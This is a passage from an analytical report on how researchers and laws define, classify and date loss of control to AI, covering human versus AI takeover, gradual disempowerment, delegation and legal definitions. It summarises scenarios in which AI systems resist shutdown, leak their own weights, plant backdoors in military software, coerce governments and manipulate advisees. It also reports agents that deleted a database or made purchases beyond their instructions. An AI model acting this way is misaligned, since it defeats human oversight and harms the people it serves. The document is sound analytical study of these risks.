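| After the ignored order | President | Probably the AI systems | Nobody |

A coder who classifies the case by who began the act will record one human seizure of power and no later event. This rule is fairly easy to apply, because orders leave records and the coup has a date. But the idea may not have been the president's. In another of Forethought's illustrations, the head of a government AI project fears that officials will misuse his work, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him.

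Asking who benefits is less reliable. The president and the systems may both gain for years, and a coder could not say which gained more without knowing what the systems want. Archigos avoids this kind of question by classifying foreign-backed coups as domestic.

Asking who can still stop the systems comes closest to what people usually mean by control. Chin and colleagues similarly put more weight on what people can no longer do than on what AI systems can do. But the loss is as hard to date here as in the example of the invented parliament. The citizens in the president's case also lost their ability to stop the systems on the day of the coup, so the coder has to specify whose ability counts.

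This choice determines whether the coup counts as a loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the term for cases in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. By that definition, the president's coup is not a loss of control if the systems work as their developers intended, however many people it disempowers. The ignored order counts only if the developers have also lost control. If the systems refused because their developer had secretly kept them loyal to itself, only the president would have lost control.

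It seems better to record both a human seizure of power on the day of the coup and a loss of control to AI when the president could no longer stop the systems. The second date will often be uncertain, but a single code would leave out one of these events.

### Whether to count human and AI takeovers separately

Some researchers treat human takeover and AI takeover as separate problems. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* distinguishes rule by a few people from AI takeover, though it says that some of the same dynamics could produce either. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* presents power concentration as the danger that remains if researchers solve alignment, meaning that AI reliably does what its operators want. A human takeover could also happen without solving alignment, because a would-be dictator may not know that his AI systems are misaligned. Davidson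 and his coauthors point out that his coup might then succeed only until the systems seized power themselves.

One reason to count AI and human takeovers separately is that one may be worse than the other. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad, because developers reward AI systems for being helpful and honest, whereas a person willing to seize the world is likely to be unusually ruthless and might be sadistic or vengeful. But he notes that an AI takeover would itself suggest that this training had failed, and that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward getting things done. In a comment on the LessWrong version, one reader recalled that several people had considered the question earlier and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

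The two risks are also linked. Finnveden argues that anyone attempting an AI-enabled coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power. The plotter has to trust the systems with the means to seize power, and cannot easily use people to supervise them because most people oppose the plot.

Finnveden also thinks a completed human coup would be evidence against a later AI takeover, since the systems would have given the plotter power they could have kept. The strength of that evidence depends on how patient misaligned systems are. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the systems are misaligned, and aligned systems always hand over power. If misaligned systems would hand it over only 20 percent of the time, a completed handover lowers the chance of misalignment to about 17 percent. If they would do so 90 percent of the time, because a human figurehead is useful, the chance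 falls only to about 47 percent.

A critic made the second argument in reply to Finnveden, saying that AI systems that had found it convenient to take over a country through people might keep using those people. Finnveden partly conceded the point. He asked whether a takeover would be human or AI if the systems were almost certain to end up in charge and were only using a leader who believed he was in control. He added that the answer would not change the practical risk, which is true, but it would affect how many cases are counted as AI takeovers.

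Adding forecasts that overlap in this way counts the shared cases twice. If a forecaster gives 10 percent to a human seizure of power and 10 percent to an AI seizure, and 4 points of each come from cases where the human seizure leads to the AI one, the chance of at least one is 16 percent, not 20.

### Scenarios from 2026

According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has written about "self-sovereign" AI agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. He compares them to digital corporations or even societies. Such agents could escape human control without removing anyone from office, so a classification rule based on the fall of governments would miss these cases.

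A longer example is Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026). It varies the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, which has one branch ending in AI takeover and another in what the group's *Our first project* describes as a sort of utopia. In the more hopeful branch, a company discovers that its most capable system, Agent-4, is misaligned, and shuts it down. In Veld's version, Agent-4 resists.

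Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies itself with China's leading AI system. Agent-4 later publishes its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen begin using it. Many let it control drone and missile targeting, and it hides backdoors in the military software of those that do not.

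The two misaligned systems still estimate only a 10 percent chance of taking over, so they offer a deal to the leading American system, which is aligned and reports the offer to the White House. The White House accepts terms that give the United States and its allies a quarter of outer space and the misaligned systems the rest. Other governments sign what they think is an arms control treaty, unaware that the AI system enforcing it will also enforce the deal.

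Governments that knowingly gave Agent-4 control of weapons handed over power, while the backdoors were a covert seizure. The final deal is harder to classify, because the White House agreed to it under threat and most of the world knew nothing about it. The outcome resembles what Bales calls disenfranchisement, since people flourish in their quarter of space but have no say over the rest. The loss of control could date from the leak of Agent-4's weights in November 2027, the treaty that December, or the end of 2028, when the system enforcing the treaty runs on most of the world's AI chips.

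Veld found it hard to predict whether the deal would hold or collapse into world war, and chose the version in which it holds largely because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo, who worked on both scenarios, thought the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but took them seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. Outcomes that recur in such exercises may reflect the designers' assumptions as much as how the world works. Veld was surprised that his ending was so close to one in *AI 2027*. Because he had borrowed the idea of the enforcing system from that scenario, he could not tell whether the similarity revealed something about reality or a lack of imagination.

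## AI scenarios in which control erodes or is handed over

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (March 2019) opens with a scenario in which people gradually lose control of society without any AI system openly seizing power. It is the only one of the seven scenarios Clarke and Martin compare that has no single point of no return. Christiano expects companies to eventually turn to extortion and theft in pursuit of profit, but no single crime transfers control.

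The scenario depends on some goals being easier to measure than others. A campaign can learn by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing her would help create the kind of society he wants. Machine learning works by trying huge numbers of strategies against a measurable score, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goals. For example, a police force could become much better at reducing reported crime without preventing more crime.

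Suppose a city uses an AI system to reduce complaints about its police. At first the system sends patrols where residents need them. Once it has made the easy improvements, the simplest way to reduce complaints further may be to suppress them or hide the force's failures. Christiano thinks people will notice such problems for a while and respond with better measures and new restrictions. In his scenario, the fixes eventually become too complex for human reasoning, so people have AI systems design them too, and those systems also pursue something measurable.

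People inside the scenario disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. Many are getting richer, and the forces taking control away from them look much like corporate lobbying. Some countries may try to slow down, but they quickly fall behind economically and militarily. In a survey like the one V-Dem uses to score democracy, experts would probably be divided when a clear answer was most useful.

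In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave two reasons why people could not reverse the change. They would have no other way to do the work they had delegated to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, and the AI systems could stop them from trying to reverse it. Carl Shulman, in a comment on Christiano's post, objected that its wording misleads readers into thinking no robot armies are involved, when any effective army would by then be automated. If Shulman is right, a coder who classifies the scenario by how control was lost would call it an erosion, while one who classifies it by what prevents people from regaining control might call it a seizure.

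### Why institutions serve people

Christiano's scenario concerns AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence even if every system did what its operator asked. Their premise is that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these institutions need human work and cooperation to function. This dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

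Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US economic output, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of output for over a century. Most consumers have money to spend because employers need their work. If AI systems do that work more cheaply, less money reaches workers, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want. Strikes also put less pressure on employers. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete, so high early wages would not show that workers were safe.

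States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to a rentier state, which lives on outside income such as oil revenue and therefore depends less on its citizens. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country's power relative to its rivals used to rest on population size but may come to depend on how many advanced chips it has, because AI agents effectively turn capital into labour. Such a government has less need for an educated or contented population.

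The comparison with oil states has limits. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive when a state stops depending on its people in one way. But Norway still needed people to staff its army and civil service, so its history does not show what would happen if a state stopped needing them for that too.

The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", an emotionally volatile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies can now behave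 similarly after a few lines of prompting.

Culture is the hardest of the three to code because it shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them. If AI-made culture changed those preferences, people surveyed later might say they were satisfied, and the coder would have to decide whether to judge the outcome by their old preferences or their new ones.

### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states, markets and public opinion may fail to keep one another in check, because influence between them can work in either direction. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape government policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers would have a similar reason to influence the laws that might stop them.

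Even a successful remedy for AI's economic effects can shift the problem to politics. Suppose automation puts most citizens out of work and the government supports them with taxes on AI companies. This solves the immediate economic problem, but citizens now rely on the government for income, and it no longer needs their taxes. If it later restricts their right to vote, they can't put pressure on it by threatening to withhold their taxes or their work.

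### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People keep their wealth, but AI systems direct a growing share of resources | AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials |
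| Culture | Human art and customs flourish at the margins of a mostly AI-made culture | People no longer understand or benefit from culture, or it manipulates them |
| State | Elections continue, but AI systems shape and carry out most policy | The state disregards its citizens or treats them as a threat |

Suppose people's income is 60 units in an economy of 100. If it doubles to 120 while the economy grows to 2,000, they are twice as rich, but their share falls from 60 percent to 6 percent, which is relative disempowerment. If their income instead rises only to 90 while the price of everything they need triples, they can buy half as much as before even though the economy has grown, which is a step towards absolute disempowerment. Statistics on poverty and health would show the second change but probably not the first.

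Kulveit and colleagues regard even the relative form as an enormous loss of human potential. It resembles what Bales calls disenfranchisement.

Neither form has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. It represents people's effective agency as a number from 0 to 1, and treats the probability of permanent loss as a separate quantity. This separation is useful because a country with a low score could be likely to recover, while one with a higher score could be close to an irreversible loss.

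### A slow build-up with a sudden end

Erosion can also end in a sudden disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two routes to an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

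Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and rival blocs have split the world economy. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Distrust makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

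A coder working from news reports would probably date this catastrophe to the day of the blackouts and look for whoever ordered the attack. Kasirzadeh does not say who ordered it. If investigators traced it to an AI system, the case would look like a failed or successful seizure of power, even if nobody gained any. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, so a coder using that list would have to choose one or count the event twice.

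One way to decide is to ask whether the healthier society of 2025 could have restored power and order within weeks of the same attack. If so, the attack was only the trigger, and most of the explanation lies in the preceding 15 years. Coders cannot test this directly, but they could compare how well different regions recovered from the attack.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the spread of disruption during the COVID-19 pandemic. This example supports only part of her claim. It shows that a shock can quickly become global, but most economies recovered from the pandemic, and an existential catastrophe requires a permanent collapse.

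Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh accepts the complexity and argues that it calls for monitoring across sectors, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. But such monitoring needs thresholds for when accumulated damage becomes dangerous, and she leaves setting them to other work.

### Why people hand over decisions

People may transfer a decision to an AI system because they think it will decide better. A health ministry might test a system against its own committee for allocating donor organs, find that the system saves more patients, and let it take over. Proposals for "succession", in which humanity intentionally passes control of the future to AI, are the extreme case. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that some people prefer this outcome, while others think it inevitable and want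 to manage it. He has yet to see a proposal with much chance of avoiding human extinction.

They may also delegate because their competitors do. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to those that give AI systems more authority, and states to face similar pressure from military rivals. Suppose half of an industry keeps people in charge and grows by 5 percent a year, while the other half delegates to AI systems and grows by 10 percent. After 20 years, the half run by people will have shrunk to about 28 percent of the industry, even if no company has changed its policy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems alone. This may make the change hard to see from inside a company.

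Every company in such an industry might prefer that all of them keep people in charge, but each has reason to delegate to AI if it expects the others to. The German and French legislators Ermakoff studied faced a similar problem. A coder who treats each decision to delegate as free consent would miss this pressure, but calling every such decision coerced would overstate it, since companies adopt most new technology under the same pressure.

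Finally, people may delegate because they are misled. In Christiano's slow scenario, investors own increasingly profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. In his second scenario, AI systems that seek influence make reasonable-looking policy recommendations so that officials consult them more often.

An adviser can gain power without any formal authority. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk becomes an actor as its user stops second-guessing it. A test before release might show that no single answer could do much harm, because a sceptical user would check it first. Five years later, the same answer could do far more harm if the user had stopped checking. The system's own answers influence how quickly the user stops checking, and the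 test result becomes outdated as that happens.

These differences affect which code a case receives. The organ committee's case clearly qualifies as a handover, and so does delegation under competitive pressure if managers understand what they are giving up. A minister who follows an adviser's recommendations a little more each year may never decide to transfer anything, so that case is closer to erosion. If the adviser deceived the minister to gain power, the case is closer to seizure.

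### When a handover is a loss

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that transferring decisions to AI is not always bad, because people are often selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and an AI system that reliably did what they wanted might handle difficult problems much better. Refusing to hand over control to such a system could be a grave mistake. The essay also argues that delegation could increase people's effective control, which is consistent with Chin and colleagues' definition of control.

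If people understand what they are handing to an AI system, can see the results and can take the decision back, it is hard to see why the transfer should count as a catastrophe. Similarly, airline passengers keep control of their journey when a pilot flies the plane, provided that they chose the destination and can choose another airline next time. A coding rule that counted such transfers as catastrophes would also have to count most ordinary delegation to experts.

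Real handovers may not meet these conditions. Members of the invented parliament knew that they were letting AI systems draft the budget, but they probably did not foresee that fifteen years later no person would be able to draft one, so their consent did not cover the main consequence of their decision. The French vote of 1940 had the same defect.

Consent may also come from only some of the people affected. If 60 percent of voters approve an automated government, the other 40 percent still have to live under it, and a vote to automate the army affects neighbouring countries that had no say. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that its agency score does not specify how influence is distributed among people. A country in which a few officials could overrule the AI systems might get the same score as one in which every citizen had a little influence.

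Later generations cannot consent to a handover made before they were born. The same is true of constitutions, but people born under a constitution can learn to read, debate and amend it. If a handover causes the skills needed for government to die out, later citizens inherit a legal right to take power back without the ability to use it. Those who agreed to the handover would have enjoyed its early benefits and left later generations to bear the risk.

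A parliament could reduce this problem by writing every fifth budget without AI. This would preserve the skill and regularly test whether the transfer was still reversible. It would also be slow and expensive, and competitive pressure would encourage the parliament to stop. Still, the ability to take a power back seems the most important condition, because people could then correct a transfer that turned out to be uninformed or unfair.

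### Could aligned AI prevent it?

Perhaps the strongest objection to gradual disempowerment is that people with capable, honest AI advisers could learn they were losing influence well before the loss became permanent, ask how to prevent it, and vote for different policies. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Mowshowitz's essay similarly claims that gradual disempowerment is exactly the problem corrigibility would solve. Corrigible AI systems broadly let people correct them, though the commenter notes that researchers use the word in different senses.

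Mowshowitz thinks asking aligned AI for a solution could work. He considers this a much better plan than asking AI to solve alignment, because people would by then have an adviser they could trust. He worries most that they might take irreversible steps first, such as making very powerful systems available to everyone. Relying on an adviser is also itself a way to lose influence, as the work on advice channels shows.

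An honest adviser might also be unable to give people what they need. It might tell citizens that they will keep their influence only if every major country limits automation at once, and they might believe it but be unable to make that happen. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can gradually stop serving human interests even while each AI system follows its instructions, because the instructions come from people and institutions competing with one another.

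Much of this disagreement depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that a system does what its user wants, a damaging race could still occur in a world of aligned systems. If it means that systems protect humanity's long-term interests even when their users want something else, gradual disempowerment is much less likely, but people would depend on systems that sometimes overrule them.

### Could owners keep control?

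The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that humans as a whole would lose power if people owned the AI systems and many different systems checked one another. Mowshowitz, who quotes this objection, replies that owners who want their systems to compete will have to let them act with less and less supervision, and that some people will deliberately set their systems free. Competition between AI systems would not protect people either, since it helps push owners to delegate.

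The reply does not show that owners will always lose control. A pension fund could let an AI system choose its investments and still stop using it after a bad year. Legal ownership offers strong protection as long as owners can judge the results and courts enforce their decisions. It offers less if owners depend on the same systems to tell them how their property is doing, as Christiano's investors do. Kulveit and colleagues also cite England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position.

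Cowen also asks when humans were ever in control. No person or group has steered civilisation as a whole, and many institutions have served people badly. Mowshowitz answers that human choices still did most to shape events, and that governments and companies tended to break down when they failed people too badly. This reply seems fair, but it redefines loss of control as the loss of a limit on how badly institutions can treat people. Coders would find it hard to observe that limit until an institution exceeded it.

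### Would people resist?

In a sociological critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that these scenarios make people too passive. According to Jedlička, Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes the problem worse but neglect feedback that would slow it down. People who lose their jobs or autonomy may organise against AI. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and film and television writers more recently went on strike for limits on the use of AI. Countries also have different laws and institutions, so Jedlička expects their paths to diverge rather than lead to one global outcome.

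Jedlička's historical examples are better evidence that people resist than that they succeed. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and automated security forces to make protest even less effective. They also warn that if only some countries limit AI, the countries whose people have lost the most influence may have the strongest economies.

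Resistance would also change how coders classified the outcome. Jedlička imagines conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced. If the first group won by force, the long erosion of control would include a seizure by humans. Fear of advanced AI could start such a conflict before the technology arrived, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank.

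A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up essay by Kulveit, argues that people sometimes consider the consequences and act against their immediate incentives. Another, responding to the LessWrong post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, asks for more concrete scenarios and more evidence. Both criticisms are reasonable, because *Gradual Disempowerment* identifies incentives that push toward loss of human control but does not measure them against the forces that counter them.

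This helps explain why estimates differ so much. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that such outcomes are a tenth as likely as a catastrophe caused by misalignment or extreme power concentration. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who put the chance that humanity would gradually cede control of Earth to AI and go extinct as a result at 50 percent, in addition to other risks. The two figures cover different outcomes. Critch includes extinction through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict after a gradual transfer, and a forecaster who counts misalignment separately might put some of those cases in another category.

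### Dating a loss with no single event

Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), proposes dating a takeover by its point of no return, the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day could come years before any dramatic economic or technical milestone. The definition applies to gradual erosion of control as well as seizure because it does not require a visible event. But it depends on what would have happened if people had tried to change course, which nobody can observe directly.

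Many years could pass between losing control and suffering the consequences. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher known as davidad, who expected an irrecoverable loss of control in one to five years but human extinction only in 10 to 20. Two forecasters who agreed on this sequence could still give dates more than a decade apart for an AI takeover if one dated the loss of control and the other dated extinction.

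Mowshowitz adds that the point of no return may already have passed with the release of r1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone can download, because humanity may have no remaining way out that it is "plausibly willing to take". By this standard, a point of no return can pass while people still have a way out that they are unwilling to take. A serious accident can make them willing again, so it could later turn out not to have been a point of no return. A coder would do better to record what people could do separately from what they were willing to do.

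Failed attempts to regain control provide some evidence that it has been lost. In one variant of Christiano's second scenario, military leaders issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. The leaders then learn that they have lost control, though they may have lost it much earlier. If the invented parliament last wrote a budget unaided in year 4 and failed to write one in year 15, it lost the ability at some point in between, and a coder should record that range. A dataset that used only the date of discovery would put the loss in year 15, and a study that ended in year 12 would report no loss.

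The failed attempt also has to be a fair test of whether control could be recovered. The parliament gave up after a month, but it might have succeeded with two years and enough money to train new staff. Whether it had passed the point of no return therefore depends on how much time and money the coding rule allows for recovery.

Regular measurement could make a gradual loss of control easier to identify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice subtle decreases in control until they have already ceded authority, and suggests following the same systems over time. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation. Their open research questions include the thresholds at which human influence becomes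 critically compromised.

Without an agreed threshold, such measurements can show a trend but not when control was lost. Suppose people's share of national income starts at 60 percent and falls by 3 percentage points a year. If the threshold is 50 percent, the loss occurs in the fourth year; if it is 10 percent, the loss occurs in the seventeenth. Hungary's democratic decline was similarly hard to date, but elections there could still test whether voters were able to change the government. A society that had gradually handed its decisions to AI might have no comparable test.

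People's influence may also fade so evenly that no year stands out. A coder could then record how much influence people had in each year, or give a wide range of dates. A dataset limited to events with exact dates would leave out Christiano's slow scenario, and a base rate calculated from that dataset would count the years of decline as years in which nothing happened.

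## What laws, reports and incident records count as loss of control

Legislators began using the term "loss of control" before researchers had agreed on what it covers. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a guide to complying with the AI Act, lists loss of control among the risks developers should assess and reduce. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents to the state.

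Two documents without legal force also define loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report*, produced with guidance from more than 100 experts, reviews the evidence on AI risks. The Singapore Consensus lists research priorities from a conference in May 2026.

### Four definitions, clause by clause

The EU Code's definition is the easiest of the four to meet. It refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", so losing any one of these abilities is enough. Because of the word "reliably", even a partial loss counts, such as when a model ignores one instruction in fifty. The Code also does not specify which humans it means, so it is unclear whether the definition covers a ministry that cannot modify a model its developer could retrain in a week.

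Stix and colleagues point out that this wording, read literally, covers incidents that have already happened. One AI system wiped a production database although its instructions forbade any changes. OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include such mishaps, because the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

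This is probably the better legal reading, but it makes the answer depend on market impact, which has little to do with control. The hypothetical parliament that can no longer write its own budget might not affect the market.

The Code also lists possible sources of the risk, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* quotes the list in full. Every item describes AI systems rather than people who rely on them too much. The list is illustrative, so a coder could still include over-reliance, but the drafters seem to have had other cases in mind.

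The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) sets a higher bar, requiring that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) changed the last clause, so that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". Stix and colleagues had asked whether the first edition covered cases where people could recover, but only with great difficulty, and the new wording does cover them.

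The same case can be classified differently under the 2025 and 2026 clauses. If people could stop a system only by cutting the power to a continent, they would have a clear but ruinous path to regaining control. That case meets the 2026 test and arguably fails the 2025 one. If an easy remedy existed but nobody had found it, the results would be reversed.

Neither edition requires harm. The 2025 edition notes that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. But both require systems to be outside *anyone's* control, which excludes a system that obeys a thief or a dictator. An AI-enabled coup would therefore not count while the new ruler still controlled the AI systems.

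The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) keeps the phrase about having no clear path but lists more ways to lose control. People may cede control passively, AI systems may undermine it, or someone may deliberately release highly autonomous agents. People could also lose control gradually as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, for which the Singapore Consensus cites Kulveit and colleagues.

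The Singapore Consensus is the only one of the four texts that plainly includes erosion, but its definition still requires AI systems to operate outside human control. The gradual loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe does not require this. Yoshua Bengio chaired the Safety Report and sat on the steering committee for the Singapore Consensus, so their difference in scope probably does not come from rival schools of thought.

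California's law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". One is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, though the law does not define loss of control. Another is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

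Requiring an injury makes the California rule easier to apply, because hospitals and coroners keep records. But two identical failures receive different codes if only one hurts somebody. The requirement also conflicts with a view, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization* reports from the research literature, that losing control of an AI system is a harm in itself. And because the law measures catastrophic risk by single incidents, a loss of control spread over fifteen years would be hard to classify under it.

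| Text | Whose control matters? | Must recovery be hard? | Must harm follow? | Does gradual, lawful loss count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | "Humans", not specified | No | Only under the market-impact test | Possibly |
| Safety Report, 2026 | Anyone's | Yes, extremely costly or impossible | No | No, a footnote sets it aside |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Humans in general | Yes, with no clear path back | No | Yes |
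| California's SB 53 | Not defined | No | Yes, death or bodily injury | Hardly ever |

### Active and passive loss of control

The 2025 Safety Report divided loss of control into active and passive forms. In the active form, AI systems undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In the passive form, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee. People may also stop checking a system because they trust it and nobody requires them to check.

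Active loss of control can be intentional or unintentional. Someone might cause it intentionally by instructing a capable system to resist interference and ignore all later requests, perhaps out of malice or a belief that AI should take over. It is unintentional when the system undermines control because it is misaligned. The *International AI Safety Report* found that researchers had paid most attention to active, unintentional loss, and that passive loss had received "particularly limited study".

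The 2026 edition did little to correct this. A footnote limits its chapter on loss of control to the active form and refers readers to a chapter on human autonomy for a partial discussion of scenarios similar to the passive one. That chapter defines autonomy as a person's capacity for self-rule and covers critical thinking, over-reliance on automated advice, emotional dependence on chatbots and the quality of information. It discusses doctors and chatbot users but contains very little about parliaments, ministries or armies.

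This choice is defensible because the 2026 edition deliberately narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability, and passive loss can happen with a mediocre system if people trust it enough. But without the footnote, the definition is wider. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts the 2026 sentence word for word and then lists gradual disempowerment as an example of accidental loss of control. The same definition can therefore include the parliament case in one document and exclude it in another.

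*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* evaluated 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. It rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not its probability. The review did not cover passive or delegated loss, so its verdict is not evidence for or against erosion or handover of control.

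### Forty scenarios, twelve with a price

The review by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, shows how a method for selecting cases can shape a definition. They searched 130 works for passages that explained in some detail how an outcome came about. They counted a passage as a loss-of-control scenario if it fitted any of four definitions: those in the EU Code, the 2025 Safety Report, the 2025 Singapore Consensus and a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

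The Senate bill's definition is very broad, covering a system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Since a case had to match only one definition to count, the broadest definitions probably accounted for many of the matches.

Stix and colleagues considered a scenario concrete enough to compare if they could estimate its economic cost. Of the 40 scenarios, 12 passed this test. Four of those end in human extinction, two in the disruption of critical infrastructure and two in engineered pandemics. The other four involve war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

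They used the estimates to define three classes.

| Class | What it covers | Boundary | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | Between the other two classes | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, notably extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

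Stix and colleagues set the lower boundary by adjusting a threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment for inflation. That assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion. The classes are useful because, unlike the EU Code's wording, they separate a mistaken purchase from a collapsed power grid.

The chart behind the classes has one axis for severity and another for persistence, or how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Stix and colleagues had no separate measure of persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both. Each scenario therefore has the same score on both axes, and the chart cannot show harms that are mild but nearly impossible to stop, as many cases of erosion would be.

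Requiring a cost estimate also favours extinction scenarios, which are easier to price. Stix and colleagues averaged $600 trillion, from an older calculation that valued each life at $50,000, and $487 trillion, the world's total wealth. They used the result, $543.5 trillion, for all four extinction scenarios, however the AI systems kill everyone. Since everything is lost in each case, a researcher doesn't need to work out which cities suffer, how long the damage lasts or what people manage to save.

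Estimating the cost of other outcomes requires many more assumptions. In one scenario, an AI security system locks out administrators and severely slows American hospitals and ports. Stix and colleagues estimated the cost by imagining that Hurricanes Sandy and Maria had each struck the whole country, which gave a range of $1.3 trillion to $25.4 trillion. They did not estimate the cost of some scenarios because the uncertainty was too large.

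They acknowledge that extinction is easier to calculate and that this may distort the results slightly. The distortion could be larger, since a third of the priced scenarios end in extinction, but its size depends on how many of the 28 discarded scenarios also ended that way.

The review excludes human disempowerment, but it includes two disempowerment scenarios by classifying them as extinction. One comes from a paper by Dung, who argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity and considers extinction the most likely form this would take. The other comes from Carlsmith, who calls extinction a "salient route" to disempowering people. The review assigns both the full economic cost of extinction. Its chart omits a future in which people survive in comfort but decide nothing, and such a future would be hard to add. If the parliament's AI systems balance the budget and reduce waste, the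 economic cost of its losing control might be negative.

Stix and colleagues found no priced scenario below $1.4 billion, and they infer that "loss of control" does not refer to minor events or to anything happening today. This inference seems too strong, because they selected works that discuss the implications of future AI progress, and few people write detailed scenarios about trivial failures. The absence of small events may reflect what people choose to write about more than what the term means.

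They recognise that loss of control can be "a creeping problem", where it is hard to say when control was lost. But their method cannot record such a case until the damage has a monetary value.

### Three incidents from 2026

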